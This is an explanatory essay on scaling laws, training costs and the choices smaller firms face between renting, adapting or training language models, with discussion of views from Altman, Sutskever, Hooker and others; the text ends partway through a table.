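# Whether scale is the main source of progress in language models, and whether smaller firms should build their own

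## What scaling means and what choices a smaller firm has

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do a growing number of other products. Since about 2020, developers have put fast-growing sums into scaling, which means building larger models, training them on more text and using more computing power to train them. People in the field disagree about how much of the progress comes from scaling and how much from better methods and data. The answer matters to firms that build AI products but cannot afford to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general models at a given date. Such a firm, whether a start-up with five staff or a large publisher, has to decide whether to pay to use someone else's model, alter one that anybody can download, or build its own.

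### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model consists mostly of parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine how it turns the text so far into a prediction. Training sets these numbers. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The ratio varies with the text and how it is split. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens.

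For every token of training text, the computer runs the model forwards to get a prediction, compares it with the token that really came next, and then works backwards to nudge each parameter in the direction that would have made the prediction better. Kaplan and colleagues put the forward step at about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward step at about twice that. This gives a rule of thumb for training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP):

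training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the rule counts only these active parameters. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active per token, on 33 trillion tokens. By this rule, the training took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

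Most of this normally goes into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. After pre-training alone, a model can continue a document but may not answer a question, since a list of further questions is also a plausible continuation. Developers then make the model usable through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. For its V4 models, DeepSeek first used both methods to post-train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do.

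Using a finished model also takes compute, about two operations per parameter for each token, because only the forward step remains. A model therefore has to process three times as many tokens as it trained on before its use has taken as much compute as its training. Popular models can reach that point quickly, especially since many now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This extra compute can partly make up for a model's smaller size. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, came close to the Pro model on reasoning tasks when it could use more tokens to reason, but it stayed behind on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agentic tasks.

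### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data or compute grows. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The researchers measured error as the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a text. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 14 percent has a loss of about 1.97.

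Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula that most later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited training data. More compute can shrink these two terms, which together make up the reducible error, but not E.

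The formula also indicates how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into size, so that ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, and they tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and about the same compute, on a wide range of tasks. Scale therefore includes both size and data, and a better balance between them can improve a model as much as a larger budget might.

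Their fitted constants turned out to be wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the curve fitted them badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla itself had 20. Rounding explained part of the trouble, and the rest came from fitting software that stopped its search too early, which the original team confirmed. The refitted version is

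L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it agrees with the ratio of 20. Some of the new constants are themselves loose (the standard error on the 2085 is 1293), so the figures below are good for orders of magnitude and proportions rather than for the third decimal.

### What ten times the compute buys

For a model of Chinchilla's dimensions, the size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, which together add a reducible error of 0.157 to the fixed 1.817. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16. The table continues this for two more steps.

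| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | – |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible error, because a power law ties a fixed ratio of improvement to a fixed ratio of compute. (With the uncorrected constants, the first step removes 30 percent, so the conclusion still holds.) The second step takes ten times as much compute as the first and yields two thirds of the gain, so each unit of improvement takes about fifteen times as much compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces this to the small exponents in language-model scaling laws, which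 make large multiples of compute produce only modest reductions in loss.

A small fall in loss can make a large difference over a whole text, because losses are logarithms and add up. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows that when the loss per unit of text falls by ΔL, the probability that the model assigns to a passage of n units rises by a factor of e^(nΔL). The first step in the table lowers the loss by 0.053, which is small next to the total of 1.97, but it makes the actual wording of a 100-token passage nearly 200 times more probable.

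The lower rows of the table lie far outside the range of the models used to fit the formula. Extrapolation of this kind can work well. The open research group Marin fitted a scaling law to small models and published a forecast of a much larger model's final loss before training it. The forecast came within 0.2 percent of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the training run, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's technical notes on one model in the series. That run used 10²³ FLOP, still less than the compute in the table's first row.

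The formula assumes conditions that developers no longer always meet. One is a steady supply of fresh text, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes a field that increasingly has to repeat or paraphrase existing text, with benefits that diminish as scale grows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will often prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, because it is cheaper to run. The formula's constants also apply only to one set of methods and one mix of data. When either improves, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, which is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, thinks the name is probably misleading, because much of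 the gain may come from better data.

### Why a lower loss may not make a model more useful

A customer cares whether the model gets a contract clause or a diagnosis code right, but the few tokens that decide this barely affect the loss, which is averaged over every token in a large body of text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39 percent) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the same contrast between smooth averages and irregular results on individual tasks.

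Some of this irregularity comes from how tests are scored. Marin found that below about 10²¹ FLOP its models' test scores stayed near chance, while the probabilities they gave to the right answers improved steadily. A test that counts only correct answers does not show this progress until it crosses a threshold. There is also evidence for a tighter link than the 39 percent suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or design, provided they trained on the same data. That condition matters because a smaller firm choosing between models is almost always comparing ones with different training data and different post-training. Published losses are therefore of little use to it, and it has to try the models on its own tasks.

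### Open-weight models, closed models and distillation

A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Customers send and receive text but never hold the parameters. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and train them further. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for the rarer case in which the developer also releases the training data and code. Licences for open weights differ. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement with providers of inference services whose revenue exceeds $20 million. Few of these conditions have been tested in court.

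Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, so that the student acquires much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. The compute figure does not include training the teacher, which has to be done first.

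### Renting, adapting and training from scratch

*Renting* means paying per token for a closed model. The firm needs no training data or training compute. Its staff write the instructions, connect the model to the firm's documents and software, and collect enough real cases with known good answers to tell whether the system works. A few capable software developers can do this, but they can change the model only in ways the supplier allows.

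*Adapting* means taking an open-weight model and continuing its training on material from the firm's own work. The data is usually the hard part, since someone must assemble examples of the task done well and check the results. The compute is modest. Arcee AI, an American start-up that used to adapt models for corporate clients, said in an interview with the newsletter Interconnects, *arcee ai goes all in on open models*, that 64 of Nvidia's H100 processors had been enough for this work. Its largest training sets at the time ran to about 5 billion tokens, and it might make three passes over them. By the rule above, training a 70-billion-parameter model this way takes about 1 percent of the compute used to train Chinchilla. The need for specialist staff has also eased. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* describes a coding agent that checks the data, picks the hardware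 and runs the training for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The firm must then run the adapted model or pay a host to do so.

*Training from scratch* means doing the pre-training too, which Arcee went on to try. Many of its American clients did not want Chinese models, and Meta, once the main American source of open weights, had pulled back. Arcee AI's *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the resulting mixture-of-experts model, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 17 trillion tokens. Thirteen people worked on it full time, using 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 processors, and an outside partner, DatologyAI, handled much of the data. Arcee trained four models in six months at a cost of $20 million, including salaries. It committed 65 to 70 percent of its capital and almost stopped selling to customers during the work. Its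 engineers struggled with the large run for the first ten days before it settled down.

By the same rule of thumb, Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twice Chinchilla's compute. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took nearly 400 times as much as Trinity Large. So a small company can pre-train a serious model, but with far less compute than the largest runs use. The final run is also only part of the expense, since Lourie, Cho and colleagues note that experiments dominate the cost of developing a model.

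Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* suggests that a firm spend a few days building on a good existing model before it considers training its own. If prompting, connected tools and post-training all fall short, training from scratch may be justified, for instance when the data has a highly unusual structure or the model must fit special hardware. Even then, training an existing model on a trillion more tokens would be cheaper than starting from scratch.

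Which option a smaller firm should choose depends partly on how one expects scaling to go, and there are three views. Some argue that scale determines how good a model is, that only a handful of developers can pay for it, and that everyone else should rent models from them. Others think the returns to scale are fading, so the leaders gain less from their spending and smaller developers have a chance to build their own models. A third group doubts that most firms need a frontier model, and suggests they take an open-weight model some months behind the best and adapt it to their own work.

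## The view that scale decides and smaller firms should rent

The case for renting starts from what it costs to train the best models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made the best-known remarks in its favour, though he has a commercial interest in the matter, since OpenAI sells access to its models. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. Capability rises predictably with compute.
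2. Each further step takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took.
3. Only a few developers can pay for the next steps.
4. General models overtake specialised ones, even in the specialists' own fields.
5. A smaller firm should therefore put its effort into products built on rented models.

The scaling laws support the first two premises, at least for loss. Performance on individual tasks improves less regularly with scale, and researchers disagree about how much of the progress compute explains. This weakens the argument only slightly, because a smaller firm is no better off if the leaders' models improve through some other advantage that it also cannot match.

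The premise about money matters less than it seems. Many firms could afford to write their own accounting software but buy it instead, because what they can buy is better or cheaper than what they would write. Similarly, a firm that could afford to train a frontier model might sensibly rent one. The conclusion depends more on the premise about specialised models. Without it, a firm could accept that OpenAI will always have the better general model and still train a smaller one that does the firm's own work better. The argument also assumes that suppliers will keep selling access on terms their customers can accept.

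### From "The Bitter Lesson" to GPT-3

The idea that computing power beats cleverness predates today's language models. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features with neural networks that learn their own.

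Each time, Sutton argues, researchers build what they know into their systems, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search or learning instead. He grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but says that in practice they compete for researchers' time.

Sutton's essay is about research methods and does not mention companies, so it is not advice to small firms against specialised models. He objects to people writing knowledge into a system by hand. The systems that won were often highly specialised, and the program that beat Kasparov could only play chess. A firm that trains a model on thousands of its own corrected insurance claims is using learning, one of the two methods Sutton recommends.

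Sutton also credits the falling price of computation, which helps everyone, whereas the argument for renting depends on rising budgets. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) give figures for both in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They assume, from earlier work on processor prices, that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by about 38 percent a year (0.14 orders of magnitude). At that rate, the cost of a training run of fixed size falls to a tenth in about seven years. The cost of frontier runs, by their estimate, rises tenfold in just over two and a half years, because developers' budgets have grown much faster than chips have become cheaper. Smaller firms can therefore afford what used to be a frontier run, but current frontier runs are increasingly beyond their budgets.

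GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Arcee's thirteen-person team later used about four times as much compute to train Trinity Large.

GPT-3 did more than any other model of its time to make the argument for scale persuasive. It had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was over a hundred times larger, and it could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic from a few examples in its instructions, without further training. Many researchers took this as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger versions of existing designs, with more data and compute, will keep gaining abilities without fundamentally new ideas. The model's generality mattered more to businesses. A firm that wanted to sort complaints and summarise contracts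 had normally needed a model for each job, and now one rented model could attempt both. But specially trained models still beat GPT-3 on many standard tests, so in 2020 it was still only a forecast that general models would overtake specialised ones.

### Altman on competitors and start-ups

When Altman visited India in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former Google vice president for the region, asked him how an Indian start-up might build foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. Zee News reported the exchange, and DailyAI gave Altman's answer more fully: "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models." He told Indian start-ups that they shouldn't try, but that it was their job to try anyway. C. P. Gurnani, then head of the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra, replied on Twitter that he accepted the challenge.

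Back in India in February 2025, Altman suggested that people had perhaps taken the remark out of context. According to Storyboard18, he said that it referred to a particular moment in scaling, but that he still thought staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was expensive. Even in its original form, the remark was about foundation models that compete with OpenAI's and did not cover a firm that trains an existing model further for its own purposes.

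The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup* reports that on the podcast 20VC in 2024, Altman described two strategies for start-ups that build on OpenAI's models. They can assume that the models will stay about as good as they are, or they can count on rapid improvement. He thought 95 percent should count on improvement, but that many had so far assumed little change. A product that cut long documents into pieces small enough for a 2023 model, for example, depended on models not improving, and it lost much of its purpose once they could take in whole books. Olson (2024), who runs the AI start-up Consensus, responded in *Fortune* that he was not worried by Altman's talk of steamrolling start-ups, though he called building such a company "equal parts terrifying" and exciting.

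So renting alone does not protect a firm from the leaders' progress. The firm also needs a product that becomes more valuable when the model behind it improves, perhaps because the product depends on customer records that OpenAI does not have or fits closely into how a client works.

### What a frontier run costs

Cottier and colleagues studied 45 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They estimated the cost of each final training run as the share of the value of its chips, servers and networking that the run used up, plus electricity. This cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), doubling about every nine months. A simpler method, which multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices, gave costs about twice as high but similar growth of 2.6 times a year. Without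 the models trained on Google's own chips, whose production costs the researchers had to estimate, growth was 2.9 times a year.

The most expensive training run of 2017, for the Go program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $600,000. GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. These individual figures are rough, accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on ordinary graphics processors and a factor of five for those trained on Google's chips.

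The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 also covers only part of the hardware's price, on the assumption that OpenAI could keep using the hardware afterwards. Buying it outright would have cost about $800 million, which is closer to what a newcomer would need upfront unless it could rent a cluster of the same size. Salaries and shares for research staff are an additional cost. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in depth, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost and energy only 2 to 6 percent.

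If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) concluded in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of the same study, that only a few large organisations could keep up. The study cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a single run might cost close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the following two years.

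Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run, so outsiders can't check these forecasts directly. If the cost was $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and multiplies by 2.4 each year, it will reach about $1.1 billion in December 2026. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of $0.5 billion to $2.8 billion.

One can also put a price on runs whose compute is roughly known. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

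cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

The estimates assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is that of Nvidia's H800 processor, and a cost of $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour. They also assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, a share known as utilisation. The table applies these assumptions to four training jobs. The central estimates use the geometric mean of the endpoints of each range.

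| Training job | Compute (FLOP) | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with three passes over 5 billion tokens | 6.3 × 10²¹ | $16,000 | $8,000–35,000 |
| Arcee's Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $3.4 million | $1.6–7.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 10²⁵ | $26 million | $12–56 million |
| xAI's Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion | $0.6–2.8 billion |

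These figures exclude staff and experiments, and they ignore differences between the developers' chips. The Grok 4 figure may be too low, because reinforcement learning made up a large part of its training and usually uses hardware less efficiently. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so at rental prices, training runs seem to have reached a billion dollars well before 2027. The method Cottier and colleagues prefer gives about half the rental figure, which would put Grok 4 somewhat below a billion. The largest runs of late 2026 have probably cost more than a billion by either method, given how fast the leading developers' spending has grown since Grok 4's release.

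### Experiments cost more than the final run

Before the final training run, a developer trains many smaller models to see which ideas work, generates synthetic data, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 9.6 percent, went into final runs.

They then checked whether two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, followed the same pattern. Both had disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared a year of this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released about a quarter later. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of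 video models, whose training compute is uncertain. Without Hailuo, the share falls to about 12 percent, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

By these estimates, the companies spent four to ten times as much on research compute overall as on their final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The ranges are not quite comparable, because Denain and Wu count dollars rather than compute and include all of a company's research, even work that no released model used. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a long training run does, so a dollar spent on them buys less computation. Still, a firm that bases its own model's budget on the published cost of someone else's final run will probably fall far short.

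This strengthens the affordability premise for a developer at the frontier. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a company whose final runs cost $1 billion in a year would need about $10 billion of research compute. For a developer further behind, it may weaken the premise. If most of the money goes into finding out what works, a company that learns this from publications, rumours or the leaders' own models can avoid much of the expense and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's share fits this, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai's share does not fit, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. The final runs cost only about $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

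### What the leaders spend now

Leading developers' spending on compute has grown a great deal since 2024. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing more slowly, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

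Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing show how much it spends on compute. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion, or 55 percent of its $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The share rose to 58 percent in the third quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The third-quarter spending included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which costs considerably more than capacity under multi-year contracts, so even a developer of this size sometimes pays a premium to get enough compute quickly.

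These totals include the compute that answers customers' requests, and a firm could match Anthropic's models without serving as many customers. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's projected $9.7 billion in expenses for 2025 includes $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. If training still took 60 percent of compute spending, it would now cost Anthropic about $24 billion a year. That is a guess, since the split may have changed as the number of customers grew, but almost no other company could afford even a figure several times lower.

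The leading firms are also committing to spending years ahead. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens and $0.9 billion a year to run.

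Such plans would cost far more than the developers' current profits. But Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, looked at how Anthropic has paid for its expansion and concluded that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. For now, the premise that only a few developers can pay is well supported. Epoch AI counted five at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok.

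### From "cannot train a frontier model" to "should not train any model"

Even if all these figures are right, the cost of training a frontier model gives a firm no reason to avoid training altogether. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model takes about $16,000 of compute by the estimate above, roughly 80,000 times less than Grok 4. Training Trinity Large from scratch took a few million dollars' worth. Before concluding that a firm should not train any model because it cannot train a frontier one, one has to show that whatever it could afford to train would be worse for its purposes than a model it could rent.

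The premise that general models overtake specialised ones might show that smaller firms should rent, but only in its stronger form. In the weaker form, a specialised model trained from scratch with modest compute soon loses to a much larger general one. Supporters of renting often cite BloombergGPT, a finance model that the data company Bloomberg introduced in 2023. In the stronger form, the rented model also beats an open-weight model that the firm has adapted. The adapted model is also a general model, with further training on the firm's own material, so it already has much of what scale provides. Whether the rented model does better depends on how far the open-weight model trails it and how much the extra training helps with the firm's own work, neither of which follows from the scaling laws.

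A model can also pay for itself before a better one overtakes it. Suppose a firm spends $120,000 on an adapted model, nearly all of it on staff and data, and saves $30,000 a month compared with renting. It recovers that money in four months, so it still comes out ahead if a new general model makes the adapted one pointless after a year. Training from scratch is much riskier. Arcee staked most of its capital on its models, so it needs them to stay useful for longer. The argument for renting is therefore much stronger against training from scratch than against adapting.

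Altman's warning about betting against improvement applies to adaptation too. A firm that trains a model only to follow a format or stop making arithmetic mistakes will probably find that the next general model does this unaided. New models are less likely to make training redundant if it uses data that no outside developer has, such as an insurer's record of which claims turned out to be fraudulent. The firm can also reuse those examples to train a newer base model. A supporter of renting can reply that the insurer could put the relevant records into a rented model's instructions and get much of the same benefit without training. The insurer could find out which works better only by testing both on its own claims.

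The best remaining argument for renting is that adapting a model takes engineers away from other work. For a start-up with five engineers, adapting a model mostly takes their time, which they spend collecting examples, checking results and repeating the work when a better base model appears. They could otherwise spend those weeks improving the product or talking to customers. This argument would hold even if compute were free, but it is weaker for a large publisher that can give the job to a separate team.

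## The view that returns to scale are fading

The argument for renting assumes that the leaders' spending will keep buying them a lead that customers care about. Critics of scaling doubt this. They expect further increases in compute to matter less and less, and ideas, data and efficiency to matter more, which would let developers with modest budgets compete again.

People often confuse three claims about fading returns to scale. Some critics mean only that returns diminish, as the scaling law implies. Others mean that shortages of text, electricity or money will stop further increases in scale. Still others think that current methods lack something that no amount of compute will add, such as the ability to learn a skill from a few examples. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and not all of them would help smaller firms.

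### Diminishing returns and scarce inputs

Nearly everyone agrees that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, but people disagree about how valuable these smaller reductions are.

Forecasts of shortages have a mixed record. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) cites an earlier forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Developers kept going by repeating, paraphrasing and generating text, and in 2026 DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than twenty times as many tokens as Chinchilla used. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) warned that models' need for compute was growing faster than the supply.

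Money must eventually limit scaling. If Anthropic's spending on compute kept quadrupling every year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion in three years, roughly the size of Italy's economy, so growth at this pace cannot last long.

A shortage would not necessarily help smaller firms, though. If chips and electricity are scarce, developers with long-term contracts get them first. If free text runs out, the richest developers can best afford to pay experts to write more. Smaller firms gain only if the shortage holds the leaders back while better methods continue to spread.

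### Sutskever and the "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever helped start the scaling era. He co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that showed what neural networks could do with graphics processors, and later co-founded OpenAI. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a start-up with no products. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He said companies liked scaling because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. But he said pre-training data is finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

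Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who also does well after only 100 hours. Poor generalisation might explain why models pass hard tests but, when asked to fix one bug, introduce another. Sutskever thinks there is a better way to learn, but he would not describe it in public.

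Sutskever also argued that finding new ideas takes less compute than exploiting them. AlexNet needed two graphics processors. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 processors in any experiment, which he equated to about two current ones. Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger and larger scales, so a company with fifty ideas and little compute might not be able to tell which one is the next transformer. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its ideas work, and that larger companies spend much of theirs on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. He conceded that more compute helps anyone who wants to build the best system.

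Commentators took the interview to mean that scaling was over. Two days after covering it, The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) added a clarification from Sutskever, who wrote that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling but that something important would still be missing. In July 2026 he made a deal with Nvidia that gives SSI about ten times as much compute. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), he said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Outsiders cannot yet judge that research, because the company had released no notable model or paper by then, despite having raised more than $7 billion. Even Sutskever holds that a good idea eventually needs a very large computer, and he has an interest in persuading investors that his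 company can catch up with less compute.

### Hooker, Marcus and LeCun

Sara Hooker, former head of the research lab Cohere for AI, puts more weight on efficiency. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation, training on human preferences, and letting a model look up documents. She also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, a weakness that Lourie and colleagues documented task by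 task.

Hooker's examples show that size is a poor guide to quality, but they are weaker evidence about compute. Falcon 180B has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual rule of thumb, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Llama-3 is also newer, so the comparison mixes scale with progress in methods. Among models of the same generation, the larger one usually performs better, as Llama-3 70B did against Llama-3 8B. Hooker's evidence is encouraging for a firm that wants a capable model it can run cheaply, but it does not show that a developer with five times the compute and equally good methods would gain nothing from the extra compute.

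Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, thinks the models lack understanding. Dubach quotes him as calling them "glorified memorization machines", which do well because the internet already contains answers to most common questions. Marcus also thinks the leaps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 were obvious, while the step to GPT-5 took careful measurement to detect. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law arguably did for computer chips, and that predicting words well is not the same as comprehension.

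Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that text alone cannot teach a system how the physical world behaves. He left Meta to work on "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. He cites, for example, teenagers learning to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever accepts the example but thinks evolution may have prepared people for driving by giving them excellent vision. He gives more weight to how quickly people learn mathematics and programming, since evolution can hardly have prepared them for those.

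### Why the gap in loss shrinks

Unlike these critics, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) calculate, in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, how a smaller developer would catch up. They compare a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold each year. Both train on the same kind of text and use the same chips and methods. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective.

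Together these raise the "effective compute" of the fixed-budget developer by a factor of 3.92 a year (1.4 × 2.8). The richer developer's grows by a factor of 14, because the budget grows too. Using a simplified scaling law in which reducible error equals 1070 × C^−0.155, where C is effective compute, the gap in loss after t years is

gap = 1070 × (3.92^t × C₀)^−0.155 − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^−0.155

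C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, which they put at about 10²⁰ FLOP. The table covers the two developers over twenty years.

| Year | Ratio of budgets | Error, fixed budget | Error, growing budget | Gap in loss | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
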